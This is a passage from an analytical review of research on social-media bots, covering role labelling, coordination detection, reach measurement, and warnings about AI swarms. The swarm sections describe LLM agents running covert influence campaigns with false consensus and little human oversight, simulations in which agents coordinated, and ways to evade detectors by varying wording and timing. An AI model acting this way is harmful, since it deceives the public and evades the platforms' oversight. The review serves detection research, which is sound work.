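The largest published test of overlapping roles is in Ng's thesis, which applies the rules to 38 million English-language posts about Russia and Ukraine by 11 million users. The thesis dates the posts to April–June 2023, when Ukraine's counteroffensive was starting.

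That date is probably wrong. The phrases Ng lists as typical of each role refer to a Biden-Putin summit, held in Geneva in June 2021, the Sputnik vaccine in India, approved there in April 2021, and football matches at that summer's European Championship. The phrases for June don't mention Wagner, the mercenary group whose mutiny dominated news from Russia in June 2023. Most of the posts behind the table therefore seem to date from spring 2021, before the full-scale invasion. Some phrases, such as "Days of Code JavaScript", have no obvious connection with the keywords Ng used to collect the data. It would be unwise to draw conclusions about the war from these results, but they are still informative about the rules.

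Ng found that amplifiers overlapped heavily with five other roles: coordinated bots (the "synchronized" role under another name), content generators, engagement generators, genre-specific bots and cyborgs. Conversational, social influence, self-declared, repeater, news and correction bots seldom had other roles. Ng concludes that many bots exert influence in several ways, while others specialise.

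The overlap looks too strong for that explanation. Ng also ran regressions to see how each role related to four measures of coordination. Amplifier, announcer, content generation, coordinated, engagement generation, genre-specific and cyborg bots had coefficients identical to three decimal places on all four measures. A regression gives this kind of result when the data don't distinguish between the roles.

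Ng's *variance inflation factors* point the same way. For each role, the factor is

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

where R² measures how well the other roles predict which accounts have this one. A role unrelated to the others has a VIF of 1, and the news role, at 1.05, comes close. For six of the seven roles with identical coefficients the VIF is 1,000,000,000,000, which means that the others predict them perfectly for all practical purposes. (The table has no figure for cyborgs.)

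Ng attributes the high values to roles that often occur together, but some of these roles should rarely overlap, such as content generators, which mostly post original material, and amplifiers, which mostly repost. The coordinated role also has a negative coefficient for coordination, although Ng defines it by a high level of coordination. The most likely explanation is that very loose cut-offs or a programming error gave all seven labels to nearly the same accounts. The roles that seldom overlap may do so because their rules worked, rather than because their bots are specialists.

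An analyst can catch duplicate roles before publication by comparing the lists of accounts assigned to each pair of roles. If two lists are almost identical, both labels describe the same role.

### Roles that change

Bots also change roles. Ng and Carley describe bots that alternated between amplifying and repeating during an election, and partly automated accounts of public figures that announced a local fundraiser at one time and urged people to get vaccinated at another.

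As with the Reddit types, a single label for the whole period can hide such a change. An account that only reposts in April and publishes the same number of its own posts in May has a repost share of 50% over the two months, so it fails the 80% rule even though it was a pure amplifier in April.

Assigning roles separately for each week or month would address this, but shorter periods contain fewer posts, so the labels are noisier. Suppose a bot posts 20 times a week, and each post independently has a constant 80% chance of being a repost. The bot will reach the 80% cut-off in about 63% of weeks, so its label will differ between two consecutive weeks almost half the time (2 × 0.63 × 0.37 ≈ 0.47).

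Using two cut-offs makes the label steadier. For example, a bot could become an amplifier when its share reaches 85% and stop being one only when that share falls below 75%. The analyst can also ignore any change that lasts just one period, but this would miss a bot that switches roles for a single day, such as election day.

### When the wording varies

Ng acknowledges that the role rules have been tested only on X, and the numerical rules come from tweets posted between 2020 and early 2023. Few bot operators used language models then, and an operator who uses one now can evade several of the rules without trying to.

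The repeater rule is the most vulnerable to language models. Tom, the invented harbour pilot, can use one to write fifty posts saying that the dam has cracked, no two of them 80% similar. Announcers that post from a template become harder to recognise when a model varies the wording, although their regular timing may still reveal them. The headline classifier may miss a news bot that turns each headline into a chatty remark. An operator can also easily shift BEND's word counts by telling the model to write "we" more often or to sound less angry.

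Rules based on reposts, links and network ties are more reliable because they don't depend on wording, but they can also fail. Only about a third of the fox8 bots' posts were reposts, so a rule based on reposts would not have classified those bots as amplifiers.

Comparing meaning instead of wording would help identify repeaters. Models such as BERT can give similar numbers to posts with similar meanings, so Tom's fifty versions would end up close together, but so would posts from fifty frightened residents who had all heard about the dam. Similar meaning is enough to show that one account keeps repeating itself, but not that several accounts are working from the same script.

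A language model could also read an account's posts and choose the role directly. There is little evidence from 2025 or 2026 on how well this works. Ng's thesis tested two older models, GPT-2 and a version of Flan-Alpaca, with six prompts, but only on whether a bot or a human had written a tweet. GPT-2 did better, though its answers seemed unaffected by the prompt's structure, which suggests that it wasn't really following the instructions. That test doesn't indicate how accurately a current model would distinguish an amplifier from a corrector.

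An analyst who tries this should treat the model as an additional coder and give it the same written definitions as the human coders. The model should cite the posts that support each role it assigns, so that people can check the assignments. It also helps to run the model with and without the account's biography, because a convincing persona might affect the label. If Tom's label changes to "news" whenever his biography mentions journalism, the model is labelling his persona rather than his role.

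### Checking the labels

High agreement about which accounts are bots, such as the kappa of 0.92 for Ng's Telegram accounts, doesn't show that people would agree about roles. Role labels need a separate test:

1. **Write the definitions.** Each role gets a description, a clear example and a borderline case. The description should concern the job and not repeat the program's rule, or the coders will only be checking its arithmetic.
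2. **Sample by role.** Bridging bots were about 1.2% of the bots in the balloon study, so a random sample of 300 would contain only about four. The analyst should take perhaps 100 accounts from each role, plus a random sample of accounts that did not receive it. Some should have bot scores below the threshold, because that is where an account like Tom would be.
3. **Have two people code the accounts blind.** They see the profile and the posts from the relevant period, but not the program's label, the bot score or each other's answers. They can choose several roles, none, or "can't tell".
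4. **Calculate agreement for each role.** Cohen's kappa should come from the original answers, before the coders discuss them. After rewriting a definition, the analyst has the coders try again on new accounts. A third person settles the remaining disagreements.
5. **Compare the program with the agreed labels.** This gives a precision and a recall for each role.

Rules for assigning roles must be tested on accounts that were not used to design them. In Ng's work on psychological biases in tweets, two experts labelled 800 tweets, agreeing on 71.89% of them, and Ng based detection rules on how the experts had made their decisions. The reported accuracy is the rules' agreement with the labels on the same 800 tweets, so it probably overstates how well the rules would do on new ones.

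Because the sample contains a fixed number of accounts from each role, the results also need weighting. Suppose a rule labels 400 of 10,000 bots as news bots. The coders check 100 of these and confirm 80, so precision is 80%, and about 320 of the 400 are correct. They also check 200 of the other 9,600 bots and find 3 news bots that the rule missed. At that rate it missed about 9,600 × 3 / 200 = 144 altogether:

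recall = 320 / (320 + 144) ≈ 69%

Without the weighting, recall would appear to be 80 / 83, or 96%. The weighted figure of 69% is uncertain because it depends on just three accounts. A 95% confidence interval for the rate of missed news bots runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%, which puts recall between about 44% and 91%. Checking more of the unlabelled accounts would narrow the range.

These figures belong in a table with one row per role, showing the number of accounts checked, kappa, precision and recall.

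## Finding accounts that act together

An analyst who labels accounts one at a time can miss a campaign. Suppose forty accounts share a link to the same little-known website within minutes of one another. Each account's history looks like that of an ordinary person who once shared an article. The analyst would notice the shared timing only by comparing the histories. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a review of research on online deception, makes the same point about studying accounts in isolation. The fox8 bots were likewise easier to recognise as a group than one by one.

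Coordination is also distinct from automation. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found little or no correlation between the two. For example, trolls can work together to harass a journalist by hand, and a weather bot can post without coordinating with any other account. The search for groups should therefore cover every account in the conversation, including those below the bot threshold, such as the account of Tom, the invented harbour pilot with a bot score of 0.58.

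### From shared traces to a network

Ng's thesis describes the usual procedure:

1. Choose a trace that accounts can have in common, such as a link, hashtag, mention, repost, text or image.
2. Choose a time window. Many analysts use five minutes.
3. Draw a network with accounts on one side and items (each particular link, say) on the other, and connect each account to the items it used.
4. Connect two accounts directly if they used the same item within the window. Each further match makes the tie heavier.
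5. Look for clusters of accounts with unusually heavy ties.

Here is an invented example with four accounts from a conversation of 1,000. The trace is links and the window is five minutes.

| Link | Ivo | Petra | Luis | Nadia | Accounts that shared it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National news story | 09:00 | 09:02 | 09:03 | 09:04 | 500 |
| Blog post about a cover-up | 11:10 | 11:11 | 11:13 | – | 4 |
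| Petition | 14:30 | 14:34 | 16:05 | – | 4 |

Ivo and Petra match three times. Luis matches each of them twice, because he shared the petition too late to count. Nadia matches everyone once, but only on a story that half the accounts in the conversation shared.

Rare links should count for more than popular ones. A standard weight for a link is ln(N/n), where N is the number of accounts in the conversation and n is the number that shared the link. The news story gets a weight of 0.7 and the other two links get 5.5 each. Ivo and Petra's tie then weighs 11.7, Luis's ties to them weigh 6.2 each, and Nadia's weigh 0.7 each. Nadia is now about 6% as close to Ivo as Petra is, down from a third when every link counted equally.

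Cinelli and colleagues applied a similar weighting to reposts in 11 million tweets about the 2019 British general election. They compared all the tweets each account had reposted, without a time window. This method finds accounts that repost the same obscure tweets hours apart, but also people who merely share unusual tastes.

Analysts need to clean the text of posts before they can match it. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese-language accounts that appeared among Japanese posts on X. They removed emoji, links, spaces and invisible characters from the posts. After this, 65.6 million posts shared the most common wording, but only 2,327 of them had matched exactly before.

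### How many matches chance would produce

Three matches between Ivo and Petra may or may not be suspicious. If two people share the same link at random moments during a period of T minutes, the chance that they do so within w minutes of each other is

p = 1 − (1 − w/T)²

If two accounts share the same link at independent, random times in a twelve-hour day, the chance that they do so within five minutes of each other is about 1.4%. The chance that they match this closely on three links is about one in 377,000. But 1,000 accounts form 499,500 pairs, so if every pair had shared three links, we would expect one or two pairs to match on all three by chance.

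People also tend to share news soon after it appears. If everyone shares a link within half an hour of publication, the chance of a match rises to 31%, and about one pair in 35 will match on all three. The comparison therefore has to use realistic timing. One way is to keep the actual times at which each link was shared, shuffle them randomly among the people who shared it, and count the matches again. After a thousand shuffles, the analyst knows how often a pair like Ivo and Petra would match three times by chance.

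Published cut-offs are often cruder. Ng counts accounts as coordinated if their matches exceed the network's average by more than two standard deviations, and Cinelli and colleagues keep the strongest 1% of ties. The 1% rule keeps some ties even when a conversation has no campaign. The two-standard-deviation rule can also fail in a small network. Among the six pairs in the example, its threshold is 3.2 matches, so it misses Ivo and Petra.

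Ichikawa and colleagues use a better test to find accounts that boost a coordinated group. They measure how often ordinary accounts repost the group, then check whether a given account reposts it more often than chance would produce at that rate. They also correct for the number of accounts tested, since a test that wrongly flags one account in a hundred will wrongly flag thousands in a large dataset.

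### Combining several traces

Two accounts may share the same links but never the same hashtags, so looking at only one of these can understate how closely they work together. Ng's thesis explains the *combined synchronisation index*, which uses mentions, hashtags and links. The index first scores each pair of accounts by how often they match. An account's score is the sum of its pair scores, with more weight on partners it matches often. The conversation's score is the average across all accounts that match at least one other.

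The thesis prints the pair score as

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ − |a| × |a|

where each *s* is the pair's normalised score for one trace and |a| appears to be the number of traces on which they match. Suppose a pair scores 3 for links and 2 for hashtags. Taken literally, the formula gives 5 − 4 = 1, which penalises the pair for matching in more than one way. Ng explains that the calculation allows for duplicates and then scales the result by the extent of synchronisation, so the intended formula is probably (5 − 2) × 2 = 6. Anyone who wants to use the index should settle this first.

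The conversation scores range from 2.57 for a coronavirus discussion to 33.73 for the 2020 American election. The average leaves out every account that never matched with another, so a score thirteen times as high doesn't mean coordination was thirteen times as common. Ten accounts that coordinate heavily could produce a higher score than ten thousand that coordinate moderately.

### Accounts that take turns

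Ng also describes an unusually orderly network in a 2021 discussion about China and Taiwan. A few core accounts wrote original tweets. Outer accounts reposted them in random order until each had reposted every tweet from its neighbouring core accounts once. The core accounts then wrote a new batch, and the process repeated. The network had three outer layers, each reposting the layer inside it.

This *round-robin* arrangement gave every core tweet some engagement without making any account repost the same tweet repeatedly. Ng suggests that it made the accounts look less like bots and may have helped them survive longer. Because the order was random, a five-minute window would also miss many of the matches. But two outer accounts that had completed the same rounds would have identical lists of reposts, so Cinelli and colleagues' method should find them easily.

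The date may be wrong, because *Tracking China's cross-strait bot networks against Taiwan* (2023), probably the original study of this network, places the campaign after Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan.

A similar division of labour existed a decade earlier. *Dissecting a Social Botnet* (Abokhodair, Yoo and McDonald, 2016) describes 130 Twitter accounts that posted about the Syrian civil war for 35 weeks in 2012. The researchers noticed the same clusters of accounts reposting one another around different events. They then found that 17 of the busiest accounts had stopped tweeting at the same moment, each ending with a repost of the same news bot. That bot wrote about 2,400 original tweets a week and reposted almost nobody. About 99% of a typical core account's reposts were of other core accounts.

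Role labels alone would have put the writer and its amplifiers in separate groups. Their network connections show that they belonged to one operation, but such connections can also make bystanders look like part of it. Fifteen of the 130 accounts posted only occasionally and seldom reposted the others. Abokhodair and colleagues call them "peripheral bots" but acknowledge that they may have been real people who reposted the botnet without knowing what it was.

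### Whether some roles coordinate more

Ng ran a regression on the Russia-Ukraine data to test which roles are associated with coordination. It predicts the logarithm of an account's coordination score from its roles. A positive coefficient for a role means that accounts with that role tend to score higher than accounts without it, if their other roles are the same.

| Role | Combined index | Mentions | Hashtags | Links |
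|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | 0.435 | 1.022 | 0.215 | 0.903 |
| Conversational | 0.318 | 0.244 | 0.409 | 0.176 |
| News | 0.072 | −0.177 | 0.131 | −0.091 |
| Repeater | 0.020 | −0.445 | 0.236 | −0.592 |
| Amplifier | −0.428 | −0.443 | −0.383 | −0.438 |

Ng concludes that bridging and conversational accounts contribute to coordination, while amplifiers add volume but are less coordinated. The result for amplifiers is best ignored, because none of the scores measures shared reposts, which are what amplifiers mainly produce. The outer accounts in the round-robin network, for example, could score close to zero unless the software counted hashtags and links inside reposts. The amplifier label also probably covers nearly the same accounts as six other labels.

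The bridging result is partly circular because tagging people from different groups is one sign of a bridging account, and the mentions score measures whether accounts tag the same people. This overlap could explain why the mentions coefficient is the largest in the table, but it doesn't explain the high figure for links, so there may also be a real effect.

Conversational accounts have a different problem, which is that the regression doesn't control for how much an account posts, and an account that posts more has more chances to match with another. Statistical significance doesn't help much, because with millions of users even a coefficient of 0.003 passes the strictest test in the thesis.

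News accounts and repeaters score above average for coordination on hashtags but below average on mentions and links, so whether repeaters appear coordinated depends on which trace an analyst uses. A fairer test would include reposts, control for the number of posts, and avoid measuring coordination with a trace that also defines the role.

### Fans, activists and newsrooms

Coordination means acting alike more often than chance or shared interest would explain. The methods above account for chance much better than they account for shared interest.

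Tests for coordination flag the regional accounts of 7News. According to a Carnegie Mellon University article, twelve of them posted an identical message a total of 180 times, with matching time stamps. Twelve accounts form 66 pairs, so whenever all of them post at once, every pair gains a match. The tweets often include the story's link, the reporter's name and a hashtag such as #7News, so combining these traces makes the accounts look even more suspicious. They are coordinated and probably automated, but they are also openly local branches of one news organisation. This is clear from their names and ownership, which the matching procedure doesn't examine.

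Human fans can be as synchronised as bots. Ng calculated how often an account's partners were also partners of one another, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the discussion of the film *Black Panther*, humans scored 0.998 and bots 0.569. Humans scored higher in four of the six events Ng examined, but bots scored much higher during the 2021 Capitol riot.

Political supporters produce similar patterns. When Ng connected accounts by their hashtags during the 2020 American election, the two main groups were Republicans and Democrats, which is unsurprising because supporters use their party's hashtags. In a discussion of coronavirus vaccines, shared mentions revealed groups concerned with mental health, financial planning and care for older people. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that memes and viral trends also lead people to act alike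 without anyone directing them.

Mistakes of this kind can do harm. In *A Synchronized Action Framework for Detection of Coordination on Social Media*, Magelinski, Ng and Carley warn that a successful detector could strengthen government agencies against marginalised groups. They propose looking only for synchronised actions, which they argue reduces this risk. But protesters who agree to post at eight o'clock are also synchronised, and have no reason to hide it. In an earlier workshop paper on coordination detection, the researchers found three campaigns in the Reopen America conversation about ending pandemic restrictions, but reported that covert coordination around protests was far harder to study. The method may therefore catch open activists more easily than a careful covert operator.

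A cluster is a reason to investigate. The analyst can check whether the accounts disclose a common owner, whether somebody publicly asked people to post, and what else the accounts have in common. Fans of a film probably match only when they discuss it, whereas hired accounts may match on a film in March, a cryptocurrency in April and a dam in May.

### The warning about AI swarms

Language models threaten this approach because they can give many accounts the same aim without the same words or timetable. The best-known warning is Schroeder and colleagues' article on AI swarms, published in *Science* in January 2026. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms.

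The main risk the article describes is false consensus. Agents enter several communities that rarely talk to one another and learn each one's slang and beliefs. They introduce the same claim in different words and like one another's posts. Someone who sees the claim coming from apparently unrelated people concludes that most people believe it. Because people often judge an opinion by how many of their peers hold it, some will adopt the claim and repeat it alongside the agents.

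Coordinated accounts can mislead people by making one source look like many. Suppose a witness is twice as likely to report that a dam is cracked if it is than if it isn't. One report doubles the odds that the dam is cracked. Ten independent reports multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, but ten accounts controlled by one witness should only double them. A reader who can't tell that the accounts are connected will be far too confident that the dam is cracked.

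Schroeder and colleagues also warn that swarms could test millions of variations of a message, harass a politician with thousands of personas, or fill the web with false claims so that future language models learn them. They add that even exposing a swarm might help its operator by making people distrust genuine users.

They propose several defences and are fairly frank about the difficulties:

| Defence | How it would work | Difficulty |
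|---|---|---|
| Constant monitoring, with public audits | Detectors look for statistically unlikely coordination in live traffic | Swarms could learn to imitate real grassroots movements |
| "AI shields" | Users can hide or demote posts that probably come from a swarm | Swarms could file false reports against opponents |
| Labelled counter-messages | Defensive agents openly post accurate information | Governments could use them to suppress dissent |
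| Stronger proof of identity | Users prove they are real, ideally without revealing their names | Some people lack documents, and hijackers can take over verified accounts |
| An "AI Influence Observatory" | Researchers and civil groups pool evidence and publish incident reports | It needs data that platforms hold and users want kept private |
| Commercial pressure | Platforms pay nothing for swarm content and publish audited bot figures | Fake engagement can increase platforms' revenue |

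They also recommend testing detectors on simulated swarms, giving researchers access to data, teaching people in advance to recognise manipulation, and having AI laboratories test how persuasive their models are. Because voluntary action may not be enough, regulators could bar platforms that refuse to comply from advertising markets or app stores.

The monitoring proposal has an obvious weakness because detectors flag accounts that are too similar to be independent, and Schroeder and colleagues themselves argue that swarms will avoid such similarity. They accept that detection can't stop every attack and aim instead to make attacks more expensive.

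Much of the article is a forecast. It cites evidence that language models can change people's beliefs in laboratory experiments, that fabricated media appeared in several elections in 2024, and that a pro-Kremlin network publishes articles apparently meant for AI systems to read. It cites no case of a complete swarm changing public opinion, and it calls the routes to harm it describes "conditional claims that may materialize". Its main historical example, Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The article's argument that AI removes the limits of cost and speed that held such operations back is reasonable, but it is a prediction.

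### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics can point out that the coordination researchers find is still crude. Ichikawa and colleagues identified 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts active between May 2024 and March 2026. These accounts mostly repeated stock phrases, and very little of what they posted was political. In the large cascades the researchers could observe, most reactions came from other coordinated accounts. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) also found unsophisticated tactics, mainly concentrated reposting and copied text. Buying fake views is an old tactic too, and Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of fabricated, AI-generated videos before the 2026 American midterms, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026).

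Operators may not need swarms either, because they can use influencers who already have real followers. In Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University describe eleven false stories about President Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance that a Russian campaign spread through social media influencers. In the week after a story appeared, it made up an average of about 8% of the conversation about Zelenskyy on X. The researchers chose well-documented stories, so an ordinary one may do worse.

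This is a good reason not to treat swarms as an established problem, but it is weaker evidence about whether they exist. Ichikawa and colleagues searched for repeated text, so they could hardly have found agents that never repeat themselves. Their definition requires several accounts to post the same wording and at least one to post it repeatedly, which even a daily "good morning" might satisfy. Researchers and platforms are both best at finding crude networks, and X had suspended 97% of the accounts by the time the team checked, compared with 22% of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts.

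### Agents that coordinate without a plan

Experiments can test part of the forecast without a real swarm. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) built a simulated social network with 50 agents, all using the same open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Ten had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other forty played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign.

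The researchers ran each of three versions three times. In the first, the ten campaigners knew their goal but not who their teammates were. In the second, they also knew their teammates' names. In the third, they regularly reviewed their results and proposed tactics, which another agent combined into a shared strategy.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared strategy | Ordinary agents |
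|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' reposts that went to one another | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of reposts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Reposts by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |

Campaigners who knew their teammates' names were almost as coordinated as those who planned together. Orlando and colleagues stress that the campaigners got no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but their appendix describes the prompt for the second version as including "explicit instructions for coordination". If that description is accurate, the second version doesn't show that knowing names was enough on its own.

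The first version is better evidence. Each campaigner could repost 49 other accounts, nine of them teammates, so about 18% of reposts would have gone to teammates by chance. The actual figure was 82%, although the agents had no information that they were on a team. This is probably because only campaigners had the hashtag at the start, so an agent with the goal of spreading it would repost the others. A shared goal was enough to produce a tight cluster, as a shared enthusiasm is among fans.

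The campaigners' posts and reposts were much more alike than those of ordinary agents, which is encouraging for detection. But the ordinary agents included both sides of politics. A harder and more realistic test would compare the campaigners with genuine supporters who had taken up the same hashtag. The network was also tiny, and the campaigners weren't trying to hide.

Other detection research also relies on simulation, because nobody has a reliable collection of real swarms. *TeleTwin* (2026) describes an artificial version of Telegram in which researchers know which channels belong to a campaign, so they can count a detector's mistakes. *TeleTwin* looks for coordination between channels rather than classifying accounts one at a time, partly because detectors trained on older bots lost accuracy on BotSim's simulated language-model botnet. Programs that recognise AI-written text are little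 help, because they classify each message separately and are unreliable on short posts in several languages.

The experiment most needed now would tell the agents to avoid detection. They could vary their wording, wait hours before supporting one another, and often repost accounts outside the campaign. Hiding their connections this way might reduce their influence, because in Orlando and colleagues' simulation, ordinary agents reposted the campaign more in the versions where the campaigners worked together more closely.

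## Measuring how far each role reaches

Coordinated accounts can repost one another constantly without anyone else noticing their posts. The Chinese-language accounts that Ichikawa and colleagues found on X got most of their reactions from other coordinated accounts. To know whether a role matters, an analyst therefore has to measure its reach, meaning how many people see or pass on its accounts' posts.

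### Four shares of one conversation

A claim that bots make up some percentage of a conversation can refer to at least four quantities. The figures in this example are invented.

| Quantity | Bots | All accounts | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Posts | 4,000 | 10,000 | 40% |
| Views by people | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 5% |
| Reposts by people | 160 | 2,000 | 8% |

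The bots post nearly three times as often as the humans, but each of their posts gets only 12.5 views on average, compared with about 158 for a human's post. The shares of posts and views are related like this:

share of views = share of posts × (views per bot post / views per post overall)

Here that is 40% × (12.5 / 100) = 5%. All four percentages are accurate, but only the last two describe reach.

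The bots also get 3.2 human reposts per thousand views, while the humans get 1.9. This doesn't show that the bots are more persuasive, because the few people who see their posts may already agree with them.

A view count also doesn't show how many people saw the posts. The 50,000 views could come from 50,000 people who each saw one post or from 500 people who each saw a hundred. And when Dani, the invented surfer, reposts Tom's claim about the dam, all the views are counted under Tom as the author, including those from people who saw the claim only because of Dani. An analyst who wants to compare roles needs to count separately the views an account delivers to other people's posts, because otherwise amplifiers will seem to have no reach.

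### A few accounts with many posts

Bots can be a small share of accounts and still produce a large share of posts. Rossetti and Zaman (2023), in *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump*, studied 67.7 million tweets by 3.6 million accounts. They classified 24,150 accounts (0.7%) as bots, and these produced 31% of the tweets. *Down the bot hole* (2020) reports a similar pattern for the 2018 American midterm elections, where about 19,000 hyperactive bots, roughly 2% of accounts, produced nearly a third of the tweets.

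Both studies identified these bots partly by their high activity. Rossetti and Zaman's detector finds only accounts that retweet excessively, so it would classify a bot that posts once a day as human. Some of the gap between the two shares therefore comes from the method.

Neither figure measures an audience. The five tweets retweeted by the largest number of pro-Trump bots were all by Donald Trump, who would have been noticed without their help.

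### What the 20% figure measures

Ng and Carley's global comparison is the usual source for the claim that bots make up a fifth of social media. The figure is a share of accounts, although the abstract describes it as 20% of "chatter", which sounds like a share of posts. Ng and Carley ran BotHunter, with a threshold of 0.7, on about 5 billion tweets from 2018 to 2021 and averaged the results for the seven events. The average was 21.9%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 percentage points. The highest figure was 43%, for the 2020 American election.

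This average weights every event equally, although the coronavirus data contain about 97% of the accounts listed. A percentage calculated across all 200 million accounts would depend almost entirely on the coronavirus discussion.

The study's other averages allow rough estimates of what a 20% share of accounts means for posts and followers:

| Measure | Average bot | Average human | Bots' implied share |
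|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets over the account's lifetime | 56,779 | 10,695 | 57% |
| Tweets per hour | 1.20 | 1.10 | 21% |
| Followers | 1,268 | 4,164 | 7% |

The first two rows give very different figures for posts, perhaps because the lifetime total includes everything an account posted before the event and on other subjects. The last row comes closest to a potential audience, but it counts a person ten times if they follow ten of the accounts, and some followers are bots.

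Ng and Carley also examined whom each account interacted with. On average, bots made up 7.3% of a human's contacts and 9.7% of a bot's. Both figures are well below bots' share of accounts, which suggests that bots took part in disproportionately few exchanges.

The study is also known for finding that bots communicate in star-shaped networks, where a core is surrounded by accounts that connect mainly to it, while humans communicate in layered networks, where an account's contacts have further contacts of their own. This finding is based on the 20 most frequent communicators in the data on Asian elections. It may describe very busy political accounts well, but such a small and extreme sample can't establish how 200 million accounts behave.

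The averages across all seven events show much less contrast. *Density*, the share of possible ties that exist, was 0.39 for bots' networks and 0.36 for humans'. In two events, the humans' networks were denser.

Excluding the event about the film *Black Panther*, bots and humans have the same average in-degree, 0.02, measured as a fraction of the highest in-degree in each event. Including it raises the average for bots to 0.05 and leaves the average for humans at 0.02, which would suggest that bots receive more interactions. However, the *Black Panther* fractions are 0.23 for bots and 0.002 for humans, while the raw averages are almost equal, at 70.9 and 75.3. Both raw averages should have been divided by the same maximum, so at least one of the fractions must be wrong.

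The 20% figure is useful as a rough comparison for other Twitter studies that use BotHunter at the same threshold, but the raw count includes false positives. Ng and Carley suggest that a share above 20% is a sign that bot operators have taken an interest in an event. But the share varies so much among only seven events that 28% would not be unusual. They also report that BotHunter classified 20% of users as bots in newer data, from 2023 to 2025. The bot population may have stayed the same, or the detector may flag a similar share of users each time.

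### Three studies that seem to conflict

Three well-known studies of Twitter, all using data that are now at least eight years old, appear to disagree about how much bots matter.

*The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao et al., 2018) found that bots amplify articles from unreliable sources early in their spread. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 stories tweeted by about 3 million people between 2006 and 2017, using the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations to separate true stories from false ones. False stories spread farther, faster and more broadly. According to Mother Jones' *Twitter Users Spread Fake News Farther and Faster Than the Truth* (2018), bots accelerated both kinds at about the same rate, so the researchers attributed the difference to humans.

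These two findings are compatible because Vosoughi and colleagues asked why false stories spread further than true ones, while Shao and colleagues asked whether bots help unreliable articles get started. Suppose that without bots, people would share a true story 1,000 times and a false one 6,000 times, and that bots increase both by half, to 1,500 and 9,000. The false story still gets six times as many shares, so bots don't explain the difference, but they account for a third of all the sharing, including 3,000 shares of the false story.

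The review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) argues that humans are "ultimately responsible" for the spread of false news because bots link equally to true and false news, while people prefer the false. This goes a little too far, since bots also contributed if people found an article only because bots had shared it first.

In *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021) measured how often other accounts retweeted each account. They studied the 2018 Yellow Vest protests in France (about 880,000 users) and the 2017 Catalan independence referendum (about 630,000 users). Among the accounts that behaved like bots, they called those with Twitter's verification badge "media" and the rest "bots". The verified accounts were mostly news organisations, journalists and public figures.

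Shuffling the labels among the accounts many times showed how many retweets each group would get by chance. Media accounts received far more than that. Bots were only slightly more central than ordinary humans, after allowing for followers, accounts followed and retweets made.

This result describes the average account. Media accounts were less than 1% of the total, and together they attracted only a small fraction of all retweets. Bots were about 40% of accounts, and they produced more content and interacted with more humans than the media accounts did. A single bot could therefore be far less visible than a newspaper, even though people encountered bots more often overall. The 40% figure is high enough to suggest that the classifier mislabeled many people as bots, which would make bots and humans look more alike than they were.

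*Down the bot hole* places bots, especially older and hyperactive ones, in the most central part of the midterm election network. This seems to contradict the study above, but *Down the bot hole* measured how deeply accounts were embedded in the network, and an account can become embedded by reposting well-connected users who never repost it. The paper also found that humans often reshared bots' posts but seldom replied to them.

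Other studies show that the result depends on the community and the topic. *Brexit and bots* reports that during a British election campaign, verified accounts in the pro-Brexit community received an average of 2,924 retweets, ordinary accounts 23 and bots 5.7. Bots in the pro-Trump community had the highest average of any bots, at almost 15. *Opinion manipulation on Farsi Twitter* examined eleven trending topics and found that the most retweeted accounts had higher Botometer scores in divisive political discussions than in apolitical ones. Bots may get more retweets in divisive discussions, or Botometer may give higher scores to argumentative people.

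The broadest measure produces the largest figure. *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (2017) simulated how information passes between users and found bots involved in 54.59% of the transfers. Involvement is a broad criterion, and the transfers were simulated, so the figure doesn't measure how often people saw content from bots.

Newer work has mostly clarified these distinctions rather than shown that one of the early studies was right. Rossetti and Zaman combined network position, activity and sentiment into a single estimate of each bot's impact. Bots promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory had less impact per bot than other political bots, though they tweeted almost as much, because their followers already largely agreed with them. This estimate comes from a model, however, so showing that bots changed anyone's opinion would require other evidence.

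### Reach by role

Amplifiers mostly rely on the reach of other accounts. *Characterizing the roles of bots on Twitter during the COVID-19 infodemic* describes bots as "parasitic" on media and celebrity accounts. Bots that shared credible sources retweeted the Washington Post most prominently, and those that shared unreliable ones favoured the Daily Caller, a right-wing news site. Counting how often these bots were retweeted would miss nearly everything they did. The number of retweets they made would overstate their reach, since most of the Post's readers would have found the story without them.

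The best evidence on news bots and bridging bots is the study of the Chinese balloon. Ng's thesis states that news bots were 3.65–4.87% of the accounts in that discussion. In the original study, almost exactly this range, 3.62–4.87%, is their share of *tweets*. Their share of accounts was 2.79–3.56%, depending on whether the accounts gave their location as the United States, China or elsewhere.

Ng also writes that news bots were scattered throughout the network and had low centrality. Scattered is right, but their centrality was low on only some measures. The balloon study used three. *Total degree* counts an account's ties in either direction. *Betweenness* measures how often an account lies on the shortest path between two others. *Eigenvector centrality* gives an account a high score if its neighbours have high scores:

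xᵢ = (1/λ) Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ

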